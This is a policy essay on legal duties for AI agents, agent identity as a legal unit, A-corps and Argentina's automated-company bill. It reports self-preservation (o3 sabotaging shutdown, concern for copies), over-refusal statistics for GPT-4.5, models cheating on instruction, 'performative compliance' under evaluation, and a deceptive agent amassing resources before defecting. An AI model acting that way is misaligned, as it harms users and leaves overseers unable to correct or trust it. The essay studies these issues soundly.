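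Some laws, such as those against fraud, also depend on intention. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that courts infer an agent's intention from its instructions and the information it received, from the reasoning it writes out, or eventually from research into how models work. IMDA warns that written reasoning may not faithfully explain what an agent did, which makes it doubtful evidence. EU discrimination law avoids this difficulty because it does not require proof of intent.

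### Unjust laws and gaps in the law

A government could use obedient agents to enforce an unjust law. If it made criticism of the president a crime, its agents could search every message for violations. Human officials sometimes delay or quietly ignore such orders, but an agent that always follows the law might not.

O'Keefe and colleagues argue from democratic legitimacy that it is better for agents to follow laws passed by an elected legislature than values chosen by a company. They include constitutional law in the core, so an agent should refuse an order that violates constitutional rights. This is a good reply for a democracy with working courts, but a weak one for a dictatorship, where the constitution may permit the order or nobody may be free to interpret it honestly.

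The duty could be less dangerous if it only prohibited certain actions. An agent that must refuse illegal orders does not have to carry out every legal one, so its developer could also train it to refuse to hunt for dissidents. This would not help where the law requires people to report dissidents, because refusing would be illegal.

The opposite problem is that some harmful conduct is legal. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that acts that are harmless when humans do them may cause harm at an AI system's speed or scale. The pricing agents that kept prices high without communicating probably broke no competition law, so a law-following agent could do the same. Holding tables at ten restaurants may also be legal. Requiring agents to obey existing law therefore doesn't remove the need for rules for interacting agents.

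### Do agents obey legal limits?

Some developers already tell their models to obey the law. O'Keefe and colleagues cite OpenAI's Model Spec, which requires models to comply with applicable laws, and similar language in Anthropic's constitution for Claude. They say it is unclear how well the models comply.

In experiments published in *Nature* in 2025, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues tested whether people and AI models would cheat on someone else's behalf. In the main task, a participant told a human or a language model how to report die rolls, and higher reported numbers earned more money. The models were far more likely than the humans to follow instructions to cheat fully. Prohibitions written for the specific task reduced this but usually did not eliminate it. The researchers also used a tax-reporting game, which is closer to a legal duty. The tasks were short, the stakes were small and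 the models are now old, so the results are weak evidence of how often a current office agent would break the law.

Google and several Singapore agencies tested a computer-using agent on a task nearer to C's. The agent filled in applications for social assistance and had to leave out personal details that the application did not need, a common requirement of data protection law. IMDA reports that the agent included such details in a significant number of cases, though its summary gives no failure rate. In its logged reasoning, the agent sometimes considered the details relevant or assumed it had to submit everything it had. It had misunderstood the limit, and clearer instructions might correct this.

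An agent can also fail by refusing too much. O'Keefe and colleagues report that GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from early 2025, refused 85–99% of forbidden requests, depending on the test, but complied with only 71–85% of permitted ones. These tests measured compliance with OpenAI's content rules, not with the law. An office assistant that refused 15% of lawful requests would be almost unusable.

*The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) accepts that the law can give AI agents duties without making them legal persons, but it warns of "performative compliance", in which agents appear to follow the law during evaluation and break it when oversight weakens. A government that required proof before deployment that agents follow the law would therefore also need to monitor them afterwards. Law-following AI is still mainly a research programme. The Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop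 on Law-Following AI* (2026) summarises discussions among more than forty scholars and does not claim a consensus.

### New duties or guidance under existing law

Guidance is quicker to produce and easier to correct than legislation. Singapore revised its framework four months after launching it. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, but the Act's high-risk duties for recruitment will not begin until December 2027. A statute on agents would also need to define them, and IMDA notes that there is no consensus on a definition. A broad definition could cover simple automation, while a narrow one would encourage companies to redesign their products to fall outside it.

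Badly designed duties can also waste users' staff time. Suppose an agent handles 10,000 requests a month and each approval takes five minutes. A law requiring approval of every request would use about 833 hours of staff time. If only 30% needed approval, as at Dayos, this would fall to 250 hours, plus the time staff spend on the 10% of requests that the agent may not touch. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that regulators would also need deep technical expertise and costly investment to oversee agents, which governments already struggle to provide.

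Where companies have only guidance and no legal duty, people harmed by agents bear more of the loss, and careful companies must compete with careless ones. Market pressure may not make up for the lack of a duty. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) recalls an old prediction that society would reject autonomous agents unless there were credible ways to make them safe, and observes that society has not done so.

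Under Article 7 of the AI Act, the Commission can extend existing duties without a new statute by adding high-risk uses to Annex III, but only within the eight areas already listed there. It could add another use in employment, for example. Nugteren discusses a broader proposal by Yousefi and colleagues for a "Risk Jump", which would make any sufficiently autonomous system high-risk whatever its field. Nugteren would also consider whether the agent can start actions unprompted and how sensitive its tools are. A rule covering autonomous agents in every field would probably require the legislature to amend the Act.

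For C's ranking, guidance is probably the better choice, because discrimination law already forbids the unlawful filter and the AI Act will soon add duties for recruitment systems. New duties are easier to justify where existing law leaves a gap, as with a coding agent that has permission to delete a company's production systems. A binding rule could require whoever grants that permission to limit it and keep a working stop function. There is also a gap for government AI agents that can use force or cut off benefits, because immunity may protect the officials who give them illegal orders.

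## Whether an agent instance can be a legal unit

A rule that limits an agent's permissions binds the company that grants them, but a duty on the agent itself, as O'Keefe and colleagues propose, has to bind a particular piece of software. Suppose the three sub-agents that extracted facts from the CVs, compared them with the advertisement and drafted C's ranking all stopped running within minutes. If the comparison was discriminatory, the agent that broke the law could be the single run that made the comparison, the three sub-agents as a group, C's copy of the assistant with its months of notes, or A's model.

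The best choice of unit depends on what lawmakers want to do with it. If they only want it recorded, so that an investigator can later find out what it did, they need a way to tell one unit from another, which agent IDs and signed logs can provide. If they want to impose a duty on it without giving it any rights, the duty is pointless unless breaking it has consequences that affect behaviour. If they want to make it a legal person that owns property, signs contracts and appears in court, it must also last long enough to keep its promises and pay its debts.

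### Five candidates

| Candidate | Can people pick it out? | Does it last? | Can they trace acts to it? | Would a sanction change behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's weights | Yes, each file has an exact digital fingerprint | Until every copy is gone | Yes, but thousands of customers share them | Retraining would, for every customer at once |
| One sub-agent's run | Yes, if B logs it | Minutes | Yes, with signed logs | No, because the run has ended |
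| C's assistant with its memory | Yes, from its saved state, though this changes daily | Months | Yes | Deleting notes would, but it has no money for a fine |
| The assistant, its sub-agents and outside agents as a group | Only if someone decides which agents belong | Usually one task | To the group, but often not to a member | Only if the members have something to lose together |
| C, the principal | Yes | Years | Yes, if records of the delegation survive | Yes, as far as C can control the agent |

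A sanction can change behaviour by correction or by deterrence. If B deletes the notes that led the assistant to favour certain applicants, B corrects the assistant, whether or not the assistant detects the deletion or has a goal that it affects. Deterrence works only if the agent learns of the penalty before it acts, the penalty would make its goal harder to reach, and the agent still exists when the penalty arrives. A penalty can't deter the comparison sub-agent, because the sub-agent will no longer exist by then.

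### Copying, merging and deletion

Human beings don't split in two or combine, so the law has little experience with individuals that do. Software does both routinely.

| Candidate | After copying | After merging | After deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's weights | The copies are identical until someone retrains one | Blending two models produces a third with two predecessors | The model survives if anyone kept a copy |
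| One sub-agent's run | Two runs share a past and then diverge | The orchestrator combines the results, and the separate runs end | Only the logs remain |
| C's assistant with its memory | Two assistants inherit the same notes | One assistant holds two departments' notes | B can start a fresh assistant that looks the same |
| The group | It has more members, perhaps with the same purpose | Two groups may become one for a shared task | Members can vanish while the group continues |
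| C | Copying software does not create a second company | In a company merger, the successor normally takes over the debts | Company law generally puts creditors before owners |

Suppose the comparison sub-agent reads a note that the manager dislikes career gaps, then copies itself so that each copy can assess thirty of the sixty applicants. The first copy marks down a woman who took parental leave. The second does nothing wrong, but only because its half includes no such applicant. Punishing only the first would leave the problem in place. Punishing both would be unfair if they were people, but with software it makes sense to correct every copy that shares the faulty note. The relevant unit for correction is therefore whatever contains the cause, here the assistant's memory, while for compensation it is whoever can pay.

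Merging makes it harder to assign a breach. The extraction sub-agent might correctly report a two-year gap, and the comparison sub-agent might correctly report that the job needs recent experience, but the drafting sub-agent might then turn these facts into an unlawful reason for rejection. An investigator who examined the first two runs separately would find no breach.

Deletion is the most serious problem with placing duties on instances, because sub-agents normally stop when their task ends. If liability ended with the run, B could escape it without changing the product. An instance is therefore useful as a unit for record-keeping, but it is poorly suited to bearing duties and unlikely to work as a legal person. The assistant with its memory is a better candidate for a duty, provided that the law treats an assistant restarted from the same memory as the same one, but it still can't pay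 anyone.

### Agents as instruments

Present law mostly avoids the question by treating an agent as its user's instrument. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, the model law that lets "electronic agents" form contracts, defines them as computer programs or other automated means. Its official comment calls such a program "a tool" of the person who uses it. Under the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, a contract is not invalid merely because an electronic agent helped to form it, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person to be bound.

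Under these rules, if B's assistant orders fifty office chairs for C, the seller has to show that the order is attributable to C, but not which sub-agent placed it. The drafters of the 1999 model law foresaw that programs might act autonomously and not just automatically, and their comment leaves courts to interpret the definition accordingly.

The instrument rule makes the principal the legal unit, the option that performs best in the first table. Its weakness is that C may be held responsible for acts it could not prevent, deep in a chain of delegation.

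### Thin and thick identity

Arbel and colleagues, two law professors and a philosopher, start from this weakness. They imagine a user in 2030 who taps "Yes" when an agent offers to speed up a slow home internet connection. The agent starts seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model, and sends cheap open-source agents to probe nearby routers. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defence contractor's access point. The open-source agents no longer exist, and nobody claims the agent that approved the connection. The original agent and its copies could count as one agent or eighteen, not including the other company's model or the open-source agents.

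Thin identity means connecting each of an agent's actions to a human principal. Arbel and colleagues compare it to the rules that make banks verify their customers. They expect even honest users to resist it, because anyone who might be liable for an agent has a reason to prefer that it be untraceable.

Thick identity means dividing AI systems into lasting units, each with a coherent set of goals, so that the law can impose consequences on the agents themselves. The argument for it is that principals may be abroad, dead or unable to pay, and that even a careful principal can't supervise every decision without losing the benefit of delegation. When a Walmart employee commits a murder, the law can examine the company's conduct and also punish the employee, who knew the plan and could have prevented the crime by not committing it.

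Arbel and colleagues use identical twins, Anna and Betty, to explain why legal units must match goals. Whenever either twin does wrong, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, no punishment of Anna will deter Betty. But if each twin is content as long as one of them succeeds, Anna will confess to Betty's offences while Betty carries on. The law should treat the twins as two agents in the first case and as one in the second. A Brazilian court faced a similar problem in a paternity case, when a DNA test couldn't tell which identical twin was the father and neither would admit it. The court ordered both to pay child support.

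C's sub-agents could resemble either pair. Two copies might each aim to complete their own half of the ranking, or both might aim only to produce a finished list. People may not be able to tell which from the code and logs, because they can't reliably read a model's goals from its weights, and two instances can behave alike for different reasons.

Experiments offer some evidence of how models treat their copies. In tests by Palisade Research, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. It resisted less when the prompt told it to allow "the machine" rather than "yourself" to be shut down. Several models resisted more after reading that the computer held their only copy. Arbel and colleagues take this as a sign that some models extend self-interested concern to copies. That is possible, but the models may have reacted to the more dramatic wording. Also, o3 dates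 from 2025, so newer models may behave differently.

### The A-corp

Arbel and colleagues propose the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, a company that humans would own and AI systems would run. This would avoid the need to count agents. The A-corp could hold property, make contracts, and sue and be sued. Its founders would have to disclose who owns it, and a change of owner would take effect only once it was on the public record.

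The A-corp acts through a digital certificate. Its owner gives the master key to a managing agent, which can then issue narrower credentials to sub-agents, much like the delegation chain for agent IDs. The law attributes an act to the A-corp if and only if it was done under a valid credential. The A-corp can't argue that a sub-agent exceeded its role, as an employer sometimes can about an employee, because the law doesn't recognise the sub-agent as a separate actor.

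A public register would list each A-corp's owners and public keys, and could also show the limits of each agent's authority. A seller could then check in a fraction of a second that an agent may spend up to $10,000 in a given market until a given date. Under ordinary company law, the seller might instead need to know what the board authorised or what someone told the agent in private. The design resembles Werbach's register, but Arbel and colleagues would keep theirs off the blockchain because its purpose is to let the state identify owners and intervene.

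Arbel and colleagues expect demand for A-corps from businesses that want someone to sue, but don't think this will be enough. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car never chose to deal with it. Some agents will lie about their credentials, some buyers of illegal goods prefer anonymity, and some platforms would rather not check. They would therefore eventually require agents that take significant public actions to work through A-corps, and require businesses to verify them. A lighter version would cover only fields such as finance and healthcare. The merchant would see the A-corp's number, and the owner's name could stay hidden unless investigators needed it, as with a credit card. Hiding the name is hard to reconcile with public disclosure of owners, and the law would have to specify who can look up which information.

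If C set up an A-corp for recruitment, the orchestrator would hold the master key and the three sub-agents would get short-lived credentials. The translation company's agent would belong to a different A-corp. A court wouldn't need to decide whether the sub-agents were one agent or three, because everything they did would count as acts of the same A-corp.

The drawback is that A-corps have limited liability by default. Today, all of C's assets are at risk if it is liable for unlawful discrimination. If a separate company did the screening, C might try to argue that it could lose only what it had invested in that company. Arbel and colleagues reply that existing doctrines can make owners liable if they direct wrongdoing, mix their own money with the company's or leave it without adequate funds. C would also still be the employer under discrimination law. But an owner who had merely invested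 in the A-corp would be much better protected.

### Would markets produce agents with stable goals?

The A-corp solves the problem of thin identity by listing its owners. The claim that it also solves thick identity depends on what Arbel and colleagues call the resource constraint thesis. An agent needs resources, above all computing power, to pursue any goal. If those resources belong to an A-corp, the agents that run it have a reason to protect them. A court can therefore make the agents' goals harder to reach by taking the A-corp's money, whether or not the agents feel anything.

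The managing agent should also be careful about which instances it trusts. Suppose one instance holds the master key and has the task of booking a user's flight to Istanbul, while another wants the same user to fly to Copenhagen. The first might let the second research taxis to the airport, and give it more authority only after it has proved reliable. If an agent shares its key too freely, other instances may spend the money on a different goal. If this happens often, the A-corp runs out of money and closes. Over time, the surviving A-corps should be those whose agents work towards compatible goals.

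The first half of this argument has some support. Garra's pricing agents charged less when overcharging led to a penalty, so language-model agents can respond to legal incentives. But those agents owned nothing. They were responding to a penalty that reduced the profit they had been instructed to maximise. This suggests that a sanction can work through the goal a principal sets, without creating a new kind of company.

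The vending-machine trials are less encouraging because the agent often wasted the stock and money it needed to succeed. With those models, an A-corp system would have had to rely on selection to remove failing agents, but Anthropic kept the shop going to learn from it. Many owners would similarly refinance a failing A-corp, or tolerate muddled agents because they were cheap.

Selection also rewards A-corps for surviving, which doesn't always require obeying the law. Suppose an A-corp could earn €10,000 by breaking a rule, with a one-in-five chance that an authority detects the breach and demands €100,000. The expected loss is €20,000, so a calculating agent should obey. But if the A-corp owns only €30,000, the authority can't collect more than that, so the expected loss falls to €6,000 and breaking the rule pays. The A-corp would need more than €50,000 in assets for this penalty to deter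 it, but Arbel and colleagues propose no minimum.

An owner could exploit this by dividing one business among many thinly funded A-corps. Arbel and colleagues think registration costs and inconvenience would discourage this, and note that AT&T hasn't created millions of subsidiaries to talk to its customers. But in *Walkovszky v. Carlton*, a 1966 New York case, the defendant owned ten taxi companies with two cabs each and the minimum insurance. The court held that this alone did not make him personally liable to an injured pedestrian.

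The most important weakness is the ownership structure. The A-corp's assets can motivate its agents only if the agents expect to use them, but a human owner can withdraw the money and close the company. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote and suggest that owners might pay successful agents "salaries", meaning permission to spend some assets on the agents' own goals. Few employers would want a recruitment assistant to have such goals. Without them, the agent mostly pursues the goal its owner gave it, and the law could usually influence that goal by sanctioning the owner.

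Market pressure could therefore improve how companies manage permissions, and would probably eliminate some badly organised A-corps. It is much less likely to sort agents reliably by their goals, especially before a fast-moving agent does serious harm. Nobody has yet tested the mechanism in a real market.

### Anthropomorphism, deception and human power

One objection is that punishment works on people because they feel fear and pain, which AI systems may not. Arbel and colleagues reply that they use words such as "want" only to describe behaviour. Even bacteria change direction when the chemicals around them change. This answers the part of the objection about feelings, but does not establish how consistently agents respond to legal penalties.

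Another objection is that a deceptive agent could behave well while it accumulated property through an A-corp, then stop obeying once it had enough power. Arbel and colleagues answer that such an agent would seek resources anyway, and that courts can see and confiscate what a registered company owns. They also argue that a lawful way to gain resources would make rebellion less attractive, and that other A-corps that profit from trade would have reasons to help stop a rogue. These are plausible reasons for an agent to cooperate while it is weak, but they give less protection against one that can move its assets or disable its opponents before a court acts, and its balance sheet wouldn't reveal its plans. They also say they will reply to objections about criminals who switch identities and about single catastrophic acts, but their section on objections doesn't discuss either directly.

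The third concern is that successful A-corps could come to control much of the economy. Arbel and colleagues respond that automation will generate large profits in any case, and that without A-corps those profits may go to a few AI companies. Governments could tax A-corps and redistribute the money, and voters could ban them from critical sectors. Both measures depend on people keeping enough political influence to enact them, and the owners of profitable A-corps could spend part of their gains opposing the tax.

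### Argentina's automated companies

Argentina's government has proposed a simpler company of this kind. On 29 May 2026 it sent Congress a company law reform that would recognise automated companies, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents*, the same three scholars' short version of their A-corp argument. Article 14, as quoted in MDZ's *Ley de Sociedades*, covers a company of any type that does business through autonomous algorithms or AI agents and needs no employees or other human staff for its ordinary operation.

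Such a company would have to declare its automation in its charter and include the word "Automatizada" in its name. It would be liable with its own assets for harm its systems cause to third parties. iProfesional's *El Gobierno propone empresas sin empleados que podrán operar con inteligencia artificial* notes that the company, not the software, would be the legal person. It also reports that, according to researchers at the University of Buenos Aires, the original text allowed a board made up of AI agents.

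Suppose an automated translation company owns $20,000 and causes $300,000 of damage. The victim could collect at most $20,000 from the company, and could recover the rest only if another rule made its owners, managers or software supplier liable. The Buenos Aires researchers warned that people who are too far removed from the consequences may have less reason to supervise the system. They also noted that AI systems can run as several instances at once, which complicates controls designed for people. An owner could use the same software in twenty automated companies, and a judgment against one would not affect the other nineteen.

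President Javier Milei defended the bill in the *Financial Times*, and the historian Yuval Noah Harari attacked it days later. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog, Harari warned that corporate personhood would give AI a master key to financial, economic and political systems. The three scholars agree with Milei's basic idea but call Article 14 "a label, not a leash". The bill makes the company pay, but it has no register of keys or disclosure of owners to help a victim identify the company whose agent caused the harm. They argue that agents will enter the systems Harari named anyway, and that personhood with those additions would make agents easier to control.

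Harari's warning still matters because entering a market is different from holding property in it. An agent can already trade through a human's account, but the human can close that account. A company run entirely by AI could keep its assets and contracts for years without anyone reviewing its decisions. The A-corp's register would show who owned such a company, but it would not ensure that the owner monitored it.

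The bill also met resistance in the Senate, where committee debate began on 24 June. El Litoral's *El Senado retomó el debate por la reforma integral* describes concerns about who would answer for an automated decision and who really controls these companies, which matters for money-laundering rules. Ricardo Nissen, a former head of the Buenos Aires company registry, told senators that the reform would turn companies into a "trap", according to La Nueva's *Senado*. Some objections did not concern AI, such as provincial officials' complaint, reported in El Día Online's *El Senado retomó debate sobre la reforma de la Ley de Sociedades*, that the reform would take over their powers.

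El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026) reports that the government decided in August to amend the bill, mainly on automated companies. According to iProfesional, Patricia Bullrich, who leads the governing party's senators, announced a plan to require these companies to have responsible humans. The announcement, as reported, doesn't specify whether such a person would have to pay for damage the company can't cover or only be available when someone complains. The victim of the translation company could recover $280,000 more if the person had to pay.

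The bill does not appear to have passed the Senate by early December 2026. Ámbito's *Presupuesto 2027, Súper RIGI, ley de Soberanía y más* (2026) lists eleven items on the agenda for Congress's special session from 1 to 31 December, and the bill is not among them. El Litoral's *Con Presupuesto y reforma electoral en la mira* (2026) explains that both chambers may consider only the listed matters in that session, so Congress can't pass the bill before 2027 unless the government adds it.

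### Electronic persons and bans on AI personhood

In a February 2017 resolution on robotics, the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider a more direct form of personhood. As a long-term option, at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots could become "electronic persons" responsible for repairing the damage they cause. Parliament also discussed compulsory insurance, compensation funds and a registration number linking each robot to its fund.

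That scheme suited machines with bodies. An inspector can read the number on a delivery robot, and copying its software doesn't produce a second robot. The three sub-agents have no such physical boundary. The resolution was not binding, and the Commission never proposed the new status. More than 150 experts opposed it in an open letter in 2018, and in 2020 Parliament itself stated that AI systems did not need legal personality.

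Some American states have ruled out legal personhood for AI. A 2022 Idaho law bars granting personhood to artificial intelligence, animals, environmental elements and inanimate objects. Utah's 2024 law forbids government bodies, including courts, to grant or recognise legal personhood in AI. Supporters can argue that such bans stop developers from shifting blame to an AI that has no money.

Neither law would clearly prevent an A-corp, because the legal person would be a company. Under both laws, lawmakers could still regulate how agents behave or require someone to record instances. An Ohio bill introduced in 2025, House Bill 469, would go further by barring AI systems from owning property or serving as company directors, officers or managers. That would prevent an agent from running an A-corp itself, although a human manager could still follow all its advice.

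### The argument from human officeholders

Legal persons that aren't human have always acted through human officeholders. A company has directors, and a state has ministers and officials. In Indian law a Hindu deity can own property, which a human manager administers. New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017, and two appointed people speak for it. Supporters of AI-run companies often point out that the law already has such nonhuman persons. Arbel and colleagues call their proposal no more radical than the first grants of personhood to corporations.

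These people do more than pass on decisions. A court can question a director, disqualify her or send her to prison, and she can refuse an order she thinks is wrong or resign over it. In an A-corp, a software agent would take over the director's role, and the only humans left would be owners, who usually have no duty to manage. The history of corporations therefore supports giving legal personality to a company that uses AI, but offers little support for removing people from its decisions.

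Delaware requires a corporation's directors to be natural persons. American rules for limited liability companies are more flexible, and the legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that an owner could write an agreement binding such a company to follow a program's decisions. Lynn LoPucki, another legal scholar, would ban companies run by algorithms because he expects them to be most useful to criminals. Wyoming and Tennessee, by contrast, recognise organisations that govern themselves partly through software.

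One objection to the officeholder argument is that a human in office may have little real control. A person could direct three hundred automated companies, spend an hour a year on each, and still satisfy a rule that requires only a named human. That person also risks becoming the "liability sponge" that Fink describes. If Argentina's senators require a responsible human, that person will need access to the agents' logs and the power to stop the agents.
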